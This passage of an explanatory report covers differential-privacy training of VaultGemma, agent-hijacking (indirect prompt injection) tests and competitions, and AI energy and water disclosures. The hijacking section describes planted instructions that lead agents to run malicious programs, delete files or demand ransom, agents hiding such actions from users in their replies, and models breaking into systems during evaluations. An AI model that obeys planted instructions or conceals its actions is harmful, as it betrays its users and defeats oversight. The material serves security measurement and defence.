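The VaultGemma paper adds that protecting each user's data as a whole would be better where developers know which data belongs to whom. Developers usually don't know this for web text, since a page about one person may come from her employer, her sister or a newspaper.

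### A harder memorisation test

Google chose its samples at random, so most were probably texts that appear only once, which models seldom memorise. Diwan, Wang and Alabi, in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, instead chose texts that a model was likely to have memorised. They used 14,460 passages that occur at least five times in the Pile, a large public collection of training text. They left out repetitive passages and those whose first half has more than one continuation in the Pile. As in Google's test, they gave each model 50 tokens and tested whether it produced the next 50.

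| Model | Exact matches | Differing by up to 10% |
|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma (1 billion parameters) | 7.6% | 12.7% |
| Llama 3.2 (1 billion) | 10.7% | 18.2% |
| Gemma 2 (2 billion) | 10.9% | 17.1% |
| Gemma (7 billion) | 13.6% | 21.2% |

VaultGemma reproduced about 1,100 of the passages exactly. With five attempts at each, the rate rose to 9.8%. In one example, the researchers gave it the first half of a SHA-1 hash, a string of 40 characters that looks random, and it produced the second half. The guarantee would have made this almost impossible if the hash had been in only two or three training sequences, so the hash was probably in many more.

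These results don't contradict Google's, because the guarantee is weakest for repeated text. But someone who read only that VaultGemma had "no detectable memorization" would misjudge what a determined attacker could extract. Random samples work well for estimating how often a model has memorised its training text, but they can easily miss the worst cases.

The harder test also has weaknesses. Nobody outside Google knows how much of the Pile is in VaultGemma's training data, and none of the comparison models is an exact match. VaultGemma's rate is 30% lower than that of the Gemma 2 model, which had a similar recipe but is twice the size. Larger models memorise more, so the benefit of differential privacy for repeated text could be smaller than 30%. Llama 3.2 is similar in size to VaultGemma but had different training data.

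Diwan and colleagues also sent VaultGemma 200 prompts asking for the contact details of people with common first names. Two answers matched real people found online, but the researchers acknowledge that this doesn't prove memorisation. A model that combines a common name with a large employer will sometimes describe a real person by chance, and the test had no baseline for how often that happens.

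### The cost in usefulness

Noise also reduces a model's performance. Google compared VaultGemma with its own Gemma 3, which is the same size, and with OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) measured the share of correct facts in the same three models' answers.

| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy school science questions | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
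| Choosing the right ending for a passage | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| Trivia questions | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |
| Correct facts in answers about science | 39.5% | 50.4% | 39.1% |
| Correct facts in answers about AI | 43.2% | 51.9% | 27.7% |

Google concludes that VaultGemma performs about as well as ordinary models from roughly five years earlier. Its performance drops most on trivia, probably because such facts appear in few sequences and the training method hides them just as it hides an address.

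A developer that adopts differential privacy may reduce leaks of training data but increase false statements, which are also a risk. For example, if a benefits agency's chatbot never leaks an address but often misstates the eligibility rules, its claimants may not be safer.

The table probably overstates how much private training lowers performance, because Gemma 3 also has a newer design and training recipe. The right baseline would be a model trained exactly like VaultGemma but without clipping and noise, and the published comparison doesn't include one.

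### Auditing the guarantee

The ε of 2.0 comes from a proof that holds only if the software does what the proof assumes. For example, a programmer might mistakenly clip the average adjustment for a batch instead of each sequence's adjustment. The model would still train normally, but the reported ε would be wrong.

A privacy audit can catch such mistakes by using membership inference. If *S* is the set of models for which the attack answers "in", the inequality says that the true positive rate (TPR) can be at most e^ε times the false positive rate (FPR), plus δ. Rearranging gives a lower bound on ε:

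ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) ÷ FPR)

Suppose an auditor invents a distinctive record and trains a small model 1,000 times with it and 1,000 times without it. The developer says ε is at most 2.0, with a negligible δ. The attack outputs "in" for 120 of the models trained with the record and 10 of the others, or 12% and 1%. The ratio of these rates is 12, and ln(12) is about 2.5, which is above 2.0 and so seems to disprove the developer's claim.

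However, both rates are estimates. At 95% confidence, the true positive rate could be as low as 10.1% and the false positive rate as high as 1.8%. That gives a lower bound of 1.7, so the developer's figure may still be right. If the auditor trained ten times as many models and got the same percentages, the lower bound would be 2.2, which is above the developer's figure, and the developer would have to find the mistake.

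Doing this with VaultGemma would be impractical, because Google trained it on 2,048 specialised chips. A method that needs less computing is to insert many invented records at random into a single training run and see how many the attack can pick out. The statistics are harder and the lower bound is usually looser, because all the records share one run. An outsider can't do even this without the developer's help, since it means changing the training data. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues report a proof and a memorisation test, but no audit of this kind.

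The table compares what each type of evidence would establish about a model's true ε.

| Evidence | What it establishes | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| A proof that ε is at most 2.0 | No attack on one unit can exceed the limit | The software may not match the proof |
| An audit that finds ε is at least 1.7 | The privacy loss is at least this large | The true ε may be much higher |
| An attack that fails | This attack didn't work on these records | A better attack, or other records, may succeed |

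A failed attack doesn't prove that data is private, though people often treat it as proof. *Synthetic data generation methods for longitudinal and time series health data*, a review of ways to make artificial patient records, ranks mathematical guarantees above attack tests, and attack tests above untested safeguards. That order is sensible, but the review gives the top rank even to studies that don't disclose their ε. A guarantee with an ε of 20 lets one unit make a result up to 485 million times as likely, so a good attack test would be more informative than that guarantee.

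### NIST's guidelines for judging privacy claims

NIST published the final version of its guidelines, Special Publication 800-226, in March 2025. NIST says the guidelines are meant to help organisations assess suppliers' claims, such as a claim that nobody could ever identify a person in a database. Near, Darais and Lefkovitz (2025) keep the draft's central idea, a "pyramid" of factors that a guarantee depends on. The top of the pyramid contains ε and the unit of privacy, and the lower levels contain the correctness of the software, security, and how the organisation collects the data.

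The 2023 draft describes an ε of 1 or less as strong protection in most cases, but says the strength of protection is less clear between 1 and 20, where many real systems fall. VaultGemma's ε of 2.0 is near the more protective end of that range. But Near and Darais consider the unit more important than ε in many ways, and they recommend protecting all of a person's data by default, which VaultGemma doesn't do.

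One suggested way to check whether a privacy unit is adequate is to write down two situations that an attacker might want to tell apart, such as "Maria's address is in the training data" and "Maria's address isn't in the training data". If the training sets in those situations differ by more than one unit, the guarantee doesn't cover the harm of an attacker telling them apart.

The unit also affects comparisons between systems. According to *Anonymization*, Microsoft released estimates of broadband coverage in about 32,000 US postcode areas with an ε of 0.2 for each user. That is a tenth of VaultGemma's 2.0, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because Microsoft's covers a user and VaultGemma's covers a sequence. A table of averages is also much easier to protect than a language model.

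The draft also advises making δ much smaller than one divided by the number of units. Otherwise, a procedure that published one random unit in full could satisfy the definition. VaultGemma's training data contains about 12.7 billion sequences, and one divided by that is 0.8 × 10⁻¹⁰, slightly less than its δ. The noise Google used doesn't fail in that all-or-nothing way, so this is less worrying than it sounds. Still, a δ with nine zeros after the decimal point isn't necessarily small for a dataset of this size.

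The draft's warning about other releases from the same data is the most awkward one for VaultGemma. Google trained VaultGemma on the same mixture of text as Gemma 2, which had no such protection and whose weights anyone can download. An attacker looking for Maria's address can therefore query Gemma 2 instead. The guarantee limits how much VaultGemma adds to her risk, but it doesn't reduce the risk she already had. It would be much more useful if a developer kept its data to itself and released only a model trained with this protection.

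Suppose a benefits agency buys an ordinary language model and trains it further on old letters from claimants so that it can draft replies. Using differential privacy only in this second stage would protect the letters but not the people in the model's original training data. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues warn that calling such a model private can create a false sense of security.

The agency knows who wrote each letter, so it can protect all of a claimant's letters together. It could use at most five letters from each person and add enough noise to hide all five, though this would make the drafts somewhat worse. If the supplier instead offered an ε of 2 for each letter, a claimant with ten letters would have an ε of 20.

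The agency must also decide how often to retrain, because privacy losses from the same data add up. If it trains a new version every month with an ε of 2 for each claimant, the total could reach an ε of 24 over a year for someone whose letters were in all 12 versions. Testing a finished model more often doesn't add to this total.

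## Hijacking tests on AI agents: measuring security and resilience

Many models now work as agents, using tools to read email, edit files, browse websites or make payments. Anyone who can misdirect an agent can exploit whatever access its owner has given it. This gives attackers a way to get private data without extracting it from the model's memory.

An agent receives its owner's instructions and the material it works on as one stream of text. If someone hides an instruction in an email or a web page, the agent may follow it as though it came from the owner. Specialists call this agent hijacking, or indirect prompt injection.

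NIST describes resilience as a system's ability to return to normal after something goes wrong, and security as that ability plus ways to prevent, withstand and respond to attacks. An agent that attackers seldom hijack can still lack resilience if nobody notices the rare successful attack or knows how to undo the damage.

### The US government's tests of January 2025

The US AI Safety Institute, a part of NIST later renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published an early set of hijacking tests in January 2025. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes how the institute's staff tested an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model Anthropic had released the previous October.

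They used AgentDojo, a free test suite from the Swiss university ETH Zurich that simulates an office workspace, a travel service, a bank and the messaging program Slack. In each test the agent has a legitimate task and comes across a planted instruction to do something harmful. The attack success rate is the share of tests in which it carries out the harmful task. (The definition in NIST's *Metrology Center*, which counts misclassified inputs, suits image classifiers better than agents.)

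The strongest attack already in the suite worked 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then used some of the office tasks to develop new attacks against this model, and tested the attacks on office tasks they had set aside. The best new attack worked 81% of the time. The new attacks also succeeded in the other three settings, so they didn't depend on details of the office setting.

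CAISI also looked at five hijacking tasks separately. They ranged from sending a harmless email to a stranger to copying and deleting the user's largest files and demanding a ransom. The average success rate was 57%, but that figure weights the harmless email and the ransom equally. The ransom task seldom succeeded, but the task of making the agent run a malicious program often did, which could enable many other attacks. When CAISI tried each task 25 times, the average rose to 80%.

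Newer models have replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet several times, so these rates don't describe current agents. The jump from 11% to 81% is still informative because both measurements used the same model and only the attacks had improved.

### Two public competitions

From 8 March to 6 April 2025, Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, ran a public competition to make AI agents break their rules, with $171,800 in prizes. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models in 44 simulated settings. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and every model failed repeatedly.

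Those totals mean that 3.4% of attempts succeeded. The paper's average attack success rate is higher, at 12.7%, because it divides by user sessions, and one session could contain several attempts. Planted instructions succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, and instructions typed directly to the agent succeeded in 5.7%.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a follow-up that dealt only with planted instructions. The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times, or 3.2%. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

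The 3.4% and 3.2% figures don't show that nothing had improved, because the follow-up used different models and scenarios. In most of its scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent also hid it from the user in its final reply. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and met the concealment criteria in roughly half of those. The 16% figure is more relevant to a company that worries about the harmful action whether or not the user notices it.

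Counting successes by scenario instead of by attempt makes an even larger difference. Attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded in only 0.5% of about 12,000 attempts, but those successes covered 13 of the 37 scenarios, or 35%. The lower figure measures how often an attack works, and the higher one measures how many kinds of task a determined group can eventually subvert.

Participants could read the whole conversation beforehand and knew exactly which action to aim for, advantages that few real attackers have. Dziemian and colleagues therefore regard their rates as an upper limit for attacks of this type, not a forecast. The comparison between models is probably more useful to a buyer. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that models differed sharply and that the more capable ones were not consistently harder to hijack.

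### Results from 2026

The closest recent counterpart to the AgentDojo tests is in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) from Reflection, an AI developer. Reflection adapted AgentDojo to its own agent software and ran 949 attacks on each of 11 models, using the same planted message each time. It then repeated the tests with a short standing instruction telling the agent to treat everything it reads as data and never as orders. The table shows the results for five of the models.

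| Model | Attack success rate | With the standing instruction | Tasks completed when not under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 93.8% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 1.2% | 0.3% | 60.8% |
| Beam | 3.1% | 0.3% | 87.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 32.5% | 5.2% | 75.3% |
| Inkling 1T | 43.4% | 1.1% | 83.5% |

These rates aren't directly comparable with CAISI's 11%, because the software around a model affects how it behaves. The last column matters because an agent that takes no action can't be hijacked. Reflection attributes Nemotron's lower rate (1.2%, against 3.1% for Beam) partly to Nemotron's failure to finish many tasks of any kind. For Beam, the standing instruction cut hijackings by nine tenths and lowered the task completion rate by one percentage point, which seems a very good trade-off.

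Anthropic's figures have also improved. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Claude Opus 5, a model from July 2026, failed in all 129 browser scenarios. Two months earlier, 31.5% of attempts had succeeded against its predecessor in 129 web environments, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged*. The earlier figure excludes safeguards, whereas the later result is for Anthropic's own software, so some of the improvement may come from the safeguards and not the model. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of two later Anthropic models, notes further progress against planted instructions.

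### The chance of at least one success

An attacker who fails can usually try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, all *k* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

With a success rate of 1%, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of getting through at least once.

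This formula can be compared with the results of several published tests. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results from one Gray Swan benchmark, and TechFeed gives results from a newer one for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. VentureBeat gives figures for Opus 4.6 when it had to operate a computer.

| Model | Success rate, one attempt | Attempts | Formula | Measured |
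|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (CAISI) | 57% | 25 | Almost 100% | 80% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 200 | Almost 100% | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |

The formula's estimate is too high in every row, most likely because some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. If half of all attempts succeed in one scenario out of ten and none succeed in the other nine, the average success rate is 5%. From that average, the formula gives a 99% chance of success within 100 attempts, but attacks can succeed in only one of the ten scenarios. Testers should therefore repeat the attempts and publish the results, as Anthropic did for up to 200 attempts on Opus 4.6. VentureBeat found no equivalent figures from OpenAI or Google for the models it compared.

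### What a clean result proves

Kimi K3 resisted all 949 of Reflection's attacks, but its true failure rate need not be zero. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that would produce a clean result 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. The limit is 0.32% for 949 tests and 2.3% for Opus 5's 129 browser scenarios. Even if testers made ten attempts in each scenario, dividing by 1,290 would be unwise, because attempts on the same web page are far from independent. To show that a failure rate is below one in 10,000, testers would need about 30,000 tests without a failure.

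Whether 0.32% is low enough depends on how often the agent is attacked. Suppose the benefits agency uses an agent to read claimants' emails, and 20 emails a month, or 240 a year, contain a planted instruction. At a failure rate of 0.32%, the chance that at least one attack succeeds within the year is 1 − 0.9968²⁴⁰, or about 54%. An agent that passed all 949 tests could therefore still be slightly more likely than not to be hijacked within the year.

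### Attackers who adapt

Both calculations assume that future attacks will resemble the ones in the test. That assumption is reasonable for accidents and for the many attackers who copy old methods, but it fails against someone who studies the agent and changes approach after each failed attempt.

CAISI's results show how large the error can be. The 11% rate alone suggests a 69% chance of at least one success in ten attempts, but a single attempt with the best new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The 3 ÷ *n* limit has the same weakness. Reflection's 949 tests all used one message, so a clean result puts an upper limit on how often that message works but gives almost no evidence about messages nobody has written yet.

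Reflection also commissioned Gray Swan to attack Beam with an automated program that makes up to 200 attempts per scenario and learns from earlier ones. In hijacking and three other areas, individual attempts rarely worked, but the program eventually succeeded in most scenarios. Gray Swan used different agent software and had trained its program against Claude models, so the results aren't directly comparable with the 3.1% result. They are still better evidence of what a skilled attacker could do to Beam.

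Attackers can also reuse attacks that others have found. Dziemian and colleagues took 44 attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5, the most resistant model in their competition, and tried them on the other models. Between 44% and 81% worked, depending on the model. Attacks that had succeeded against the weakest models rarely worked on the strongest, so a supplier that tests its agent only with attacks developed against weak models may overestimate the agent's security.

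### How a fixed test wears out

The organisers of the first competition turned 4,700 of its successful attacks into a benchmark. In 2025, ten attempts were enough to make most models break nearly every rule in it. TechFeed reports that by August 2026 Anthropic had replaced the benchmark because Claude models had come close to a perfect score. The replacement has 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios.

Once most models score near zero, a benchmark can no longer distinguish good models from excellent ones. Developers can also train their models on published attacks, which improves the score without necessarily helping against new attacks. Dziemian and colleagues cite research in which adaptive attacks easily got past defences with a reported attack success rate of 0%. Gray Swan has responded by repeating its competition with new scenarios and current models, most recently in August 2026.

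When testers change the attacks, they lose the stable baseline that a recurring test needs. Suppose an agent's old version had a 2% attack success rate last year and its new version has 4% against this year's attacks. The agent may have become weaker, or the attacks may have become stronger. Testers can find out by running this year's attacks on the old version too. If 9% of them succeed, the new version is an improvement.

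The old suite is easy to repeat and still worth running after every software update. If the success rate of familiar attacks rises from 0% to 5%, something has broken. A rate that stays at 0% is much weaker evidence that the agent is secure, so organisations should still commission new attacks.

### Measuring recovery

No test can guarantee that an agent will never do something harmful, so organisations also need to know how quickly they can stop it and repair the damage. NIST's Playbook suggests tracking downtime, response times and time to repair. An organisation can calculate these from a simple log. Suppose the benefits agency's agent updates 40 claimants' records an hour, and a planted instruction makes it enter wrong bank details.

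| Event | When | Metric |
|---|---|---|
| The agent enters the first wrong details | Monday, 9:00 | |
| A clerk notices | Monday, 15:00 | Time to detect: 6 hours |
| Staff disconnect the agent | Monday, 15:20 | Time to contain: 20 minutes |
| Staff finish correcting the records and restart the agent | Wednesday, 12:00 | Time to restore: 44 hours 40 minutes |

The agent corrupts about 253 records before staff disconnect it. If an automatic check had detected the problem within an hour, the agent would have corrupted about 53, or 79% fewer. To get the same expected reduction through prevention alone, the agency would have to cut its attack success rate by 79%, which could be much harder than adding a check. Fast recovery helps much less when the harm is irreversible, such as when an agent sends a medical file to a stranger.

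An agent's own account of its work is a poor way to detect hijacking. When Opus 4.5 took a harmful action in the follow-up competition, its final reply met the concealment criteria about 24% of the time, compared with 53% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The agency therefore needs a separate record of what the agent does, and a person or automated system to check it.

Another useful metric is the share of failures that degrade safely, meaning that the system stops or hands over to a person before it does harm. To measure it, testers cause faults on purpose. For example, they might cut off a database, feed the agent damaged files or plant an instruction. If 41 of 50 such tests end safely, the share is 82%, though with so few tests the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 69% to 90%. The other nine cases deserve individual study, because one may be far worse than the rest.

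Detection and repair involve people, so the agency can measure them only by rehearsing an incident. NIST recommends red-team exercises that check whether a system can return to normal. Staff who know the date of a rehearsal will probably react faster than usual, so at least some rehearsals should be unannounced. The agency should also record its slowest time, since the average could be one hour even if one incident went unnoticed all weekend.

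Organisations seem to publish far less about recovery than about attack success rates. CAISI's tests, Reflection's hijacking tests and both competitions all count successful attacks, and none times recovery. This is partly because a developer can measure attack success in a laboratory, whereas recovery depends on each customer's staff, logs and backups. An organisation also has little to gain from announcing that it was slow to notice a hijacked agent. The information that does become public tends to follow an embarrassment. For example, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed in July 2026 that a review of test transcripts had uncovered three break-ins by the company's models.

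In January 2026, CAISI asked companies and researchers how to measure and improve the security of AI agents (CAISI, 2026). A shared definition of time to detect would be an easy first step. If one organisation measures from the agent's first wrong action and another from the first complaint, the second can report a shorter time even if it is slower to notice.

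## Google and Mistral: measuring energy, carbon and water use

NIST's framework asks organisations to assess the environmental impact of their AI systems, although the White House has told the institute to remove references to climate change. A company that uses a model over the internet can't measure the model's impact directly, so it depends on the developer's figures. In the summer of 2025, Google reported 0.03 grams of carbon dioxide for a typical prompt to its Gemini assistant, and the French company Mistral AI reported 1.14 grams for a page-long answer from its own assistant. The companies counted such different things that these figures can't show whose model is cleaner.

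### What Google counted

In *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured the electricity that Google's machines used to answer text prompts in May 2025. The median prompt used 0.24 watt-hours (Wh), enough to run a 100-watt television for just under nine seconds. It also consumed 0.26 millilitres of water, about five drops, and produced emissions of 0.03 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent (CO₂e), a unit that converts other greenhouse gases into the amount of carbon dioxide with the same warming effect.

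Any such result depends on the system boundary, which is the set of activities counted. Google's boundary for energy has four parts.

| Part | Energy per median prompt |
|---|---|
| AI chips while they work | 0.14 Wh |
| Processors and memory of the host machines | 0.06 Wh |
| Idle machines kept ready for surges and breakdowns | 0.02 Wh |
| Data-centre overhead, such as cooling and power conversion | 0.02 Wh |
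| Total | 0.24 Wh |

Training the model falls outside the boundary, as do data storage, the user's phone or laptop, and the internet connection.

Many earlier studies counted only the AI chips and ran them at full load. When Google used that method, its estimate fell to 0.10 Wh, 0.02 grams of CO₂e and 0.12 millilitres of water. Leaving out the other three parts lowers the energy figure from 0.24 to 0.14 Wh. The rest of the drop comes from counting only the most efficient tenth of Google's data centres. Google calls the smaller figure "an optimistic scenario at best". A buyer who compared one supplier's chips-only 0.10 Wh with another's full 0.24 Wh would think the first more than twice as efficient, even if their systems were identical. Elsworth and colleagues also cite two sets of measurements that differed sixfold for the same open model, Llama 3.1 70B.

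### How Google found the median

Google calculated the average energy per prompt for each model behind Gemini, listed the models from lowest to highest, and counted prompts along the list until it reached the halfway point. It published the average for the model at that point and didn't rank individual prompts. Elsworth and colleagues prefer this figure to an overall average because a few prompts that use a lot of energy would pull an average far from the energy use of a typical user's prompt.

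That is a fair reason, but a median of this kind can change abruptly. Suppose a small model uses 0.2 Wh per prompt and a large one uses 5 Wh, and the large one answers 51% of prompts. The median is 5 Wh. If the company moves 2% of all prompts to the small model, the median falls 25-fold to 0.2 Wh, while total energy use falls by only about 4%.

Google reports that the energy used by its median prompt fell 33-fold between May 2024 and May 2025. It attributes a factor of 23 to model improvements and a factor of 1.4 to keeping machines busier. The study doesn't give the overall averages needed to confirm that efficiency improved this much, though it may have.

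### Mistral's life-cycle assessment

A life-cycle assessment adds up a product's environmental effects from the extraction of raw materials onwards. Mistral AI's *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI* (2025) reports one for its model Large 2. By January 2025, the model had caused emissions of 20,400 tonnes of CO₂e and consumed 281,000 cubic metres of water. A 400-token response from Le Chat, the company's assistant, adds 1.14 grams of CO₂e and 45 millilitres of water. Unlike Google, Mistral also estimated the depletion of metals and minerals.

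It is unclear whether the 20,400 tonnes cover only training or also use. Mistral presents them as the footprint of training but adds "after 18 months of usage", and The Decoder's *Mistral AI publishes the first comprehensive life cycle assessment* describes them as covering both training and operation. Mistral released Large 2 only in July 2024, so the 18 months presumably include its development.

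Mistral's figures include the manufacture of servers. According to Carbone 4's *A New Milestone for Environmental Transparency in Generative AI*, making chips and data centres accounts for a significant share of emissions, although electricity is the main source. Carbone 4, a French consultancy, did the assessment for Mistral with support from ADEME, the French environment agency. Two other consultancies, Resilio and Hubblo, then reviewed it.

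Outside reviewers can catch a wrong method or a missing stage, but they can't supply unpublished data. Mistral AI calls its study a "first approximation" because it had to estimate the effects of making AI chips, and Carbone 4 wants Nvidia and other manufacturers to disclose more. Google had no comparable review, and its *Innovating across our operations and supply chain* states in a footnote that nobody has independently verified its prompt estimates.

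### Why the two results can't be ranked

| | Google | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | Median text prompt, of unstated length | Response of 400 tokens, about 300 words |
| Energy | 0.24 Wh | Not published |
| Carbon | 0.03 g | 1.14 g |
| Water | 0.26 mL | 45 mL |
| Carbon from electricity | After clean-power purchases | From the local grid |
| Hardware manufacture | AI chips and host machines, for carbon only | Included |
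| Training | Left out | In a separate total |

On these figures, a Mistral response causes 38 times as much carbon emissions as a Gemini prompt. But Mistral's figure is in effect an average for a page of text, while Google's is for its median model. Half of Google's prompts went to models at least as heavy as that one, and nobody outside the company knows how long the answers were. Mistral AI found that impact rises roughly in proportion to a model's size, so the comparison may also be between a large model and a small one.

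Training could account for most of a response's emissions, depending on how many responses the model produces. If all 20,400 tonnes came from training and Large 2 produced a billion responses in its lifetime, each response's share would be 20.4 grams, or 18 times the published 1.14 grams. Over 100 billion responses, the share would be 0.2 grams. A model that is replaced after a few months may never produce that many.

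### One amount of electricity, two carbon figures

Companies have two ways to calculate the carbon emissions from their electricity. The location-based method uses the average emissions of the local grid. The market-based method credits a company for the clean power it has contracted to buy, even if that power is generated far from the data centre.

For 2024, Google's local grids emitted an average of 345 grams of CO₂e per kilowatt-hour (kWh). After its clean-power purchases, the market-based figure was 94 grams. A million kWh therefore causes either 345 tonnes or 94 tonnes. The same choice changes the figure for the median prompt:

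| | Local grid | After clean-power purchases |
|---|---|---|
| 0.24 Wh of electricity | 0.083 g | 0.023 g |
| Hardware and other sources | 0.010 g | 0.010 g |
| Total | 0.093 g | 0.033 g |

Google published the second total, rounded to 0.03. Using the first total instead reduces the gap between Google's figure and Mistral's figure for a response from 38-fold to about 12-fold, with no change in hardware.

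Supporters of the market-based method say that a long contract can help finance a wind farm that nobody would otherwise build, and that the location-based method gives the buyer no credit for this. But a company can also buy certificates from an old hydroelectric dam that would have produced the same power anyway. Carbone 4 says current accounting rules for "green" electricity do little to speed up decarbonisation. The market-based figure is useful for judging a company's electricity purchases if they add clean power. For comparing the efficiency of two models, energy use is a better measure than either carbon figure because it doesn't depend on the grid.

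Mistral gave no energy figure, and an outsider can't work one out. If all 1.14 grams of CO2 equivalent came from electricity, each response would use 2.9 Wh on a grid emitting 400 grams per kWh, or 28.5 Wh on one emitting 40 grams.

### The critics of Google's study

Shaolei Ren, who studies computing's water use at the University of California, Riverside, objects that Google ignored the water that power stations consume. "They're just hiding the critical information," Ren told The Verge. Mukherjee (2026) repeated the criticism in November in *Today I learned a single Google Gemini query uses about five drops*.

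Google's paper bases its energy boundary on "operational control", meaning that Google counts what it can change, and its water figure covers only cooling at data centres. Google doesn't run the power stations that supply them, but it counts their carbon, so it would be more consistent to count their water too. If we assume that the power stations evaporate 3 litres per kWh, the median prompt would use another 0.72 millilitres, for a total of about 1 millilitre. That is almost four times the published figure, but still far below Mistral's 45 millilitres.

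Where a data centre uses water matters as much as how much it uses, because taking a litre affects a desert town more than a town beside a large lake. Elsworth and colleagues say new Google data centres in areas of high water stress will normally use air cooling. This partly addresses the concern about local supplies, but air cooling uses more energy, which is why Google cools with water elsewhere.

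Another critic, Mytton, notes in *The environmental impact of Google Gemini AI text prompts* that Google never precisely defines a prompt. The Decoder complains that the study omits heavier tasks, such as generating images or analysing documents. Google's paper also leaves training to future work. Even so, Crownhart (2025), in *In a first, Google has released data on how much energy*, called the study the most transparent estimate yet from a large technology company with a popular AI product. That seems right, because critics could identify these gaps only after Google had published what its estimate covered.

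### Smaller prompts, larger totals

Gemini's total energy use can rise even as the energy per prompt falls. Suppose, using invented volumes, that it answered 20 million text prompts a day in May 2024 and a billion a day a year later. The 33-fold fall over that year took the median prompt from about 7.9 Wh to 0.24 Wh. Total use would still have risen by half, from about 158 to 240 megawatt-hours a day. These totals are rough because they multiply a median by a volume.

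Google's company-wide electricity use rose from 31 terawatt-hours in 2024 to 43 in 2025, according to *Google's exponential path to climate-wrecking digital bloat* (Joshi, 2026). Joshi says generative AI almost certainly caused the increase. *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (Axios, 2026) reports that electricity use rose by 37%, water use by 34% and greenhouse gas emissions by 18%. The rise in emissions came mostly from making AI hardware. Emissions from electricity fell by 3% in the same year, which shows how much clean-power purchases can affect a company's emissions accounts.

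A billion median prompts a day would use about 0.09 terawatt-hours a year, or 0.2% of Google's total consumption, so the prompt figure explains almost nothing about why that consumption is growing. The small share doesn't prove that the figure is wrong, because the total also covers search, video, cloud customers and training.

In its defence, Google estimates that its 2025 emissions would have been five times as large without clean-energy contracts and efficiency work, Trellis reports. That estimate is compatible with a counterpoint from the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather, who writes in Skeptical Science's *The real energy use of agentic AI* that AI chips have become about 150 times more efficient since 2016 without reducing AI's total energy use. He attributes the lack of a reduction to the kind of rebound effect that NIST's Playbook warns about.

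### Long reasoning and agents

In 2026, Google was still citing its May 2025 figure for a single prompt. The newer figures for heavier uses are mostly estimates by outside researchers.

A model that reasons at length before answering generates many more tokens. *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling*, a Microsoft study by Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues, puts the median energy use of an ordinary query at 0.31 Wh under realistic conditions. According to IntuitionLabs, the study's figure for a long reasoning response is 3.91 Wh, about 13 times as much. If a tenth of all queries need long reasoning, the average becomes 0.9 × 0.31 + 0.1 × 3.91, or 0.67 Wh, which more than doubles total energy use. Oviedo and colleagues think improvements in models, software and chips could together cut energy use by a factor of 8 to 20.

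Agents use far more energy per prompt, since one instruction can trigger dozens of model calls. Hausfather analysed eight weeks of his own work with the coding agent Claude Code, in which 1,138 prompts involved more than 14,000 calls and 3.2 billion tokens. He estimates that this used about 170 kWh, or 150 Wh per prompt, which is about 600 times the energy of Google's median prompt. The plausible range is wide, from 60 to 290 Wh per prompt, partly because Anthropic publishes no energy figures per prompt or token.

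Hausfather is an unusually heavy user. In September 2026, Sustainable AI Group released CLEER, a method for estimating the energy use of closed models. The group found that a typical agent session used 27 times as much energy as a typical chat with the same model, and a heavy session used over 100 times as much. Its estimates for Gemini rely on Google's disclosure, so they can't serve as an independent check on it.

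Even rare agent tasks can account for most of the energy used. If one Gemini prompt in a hundred used 150 Wh and the rest used 0.24 Wh, the average would be 1.7 Wh, seven times the published figure, while the median would stay at 0.24 Wh. A benefits agency that handled 10,000 claims a month with one ordinary prompt each would use 2.4 kWh a month. With an agent as energy-intensive as Hausfather's, at 150 Wh per claim, it would use 1,500 kWh a month, more than an average American home.

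### Standards and disclosure rules

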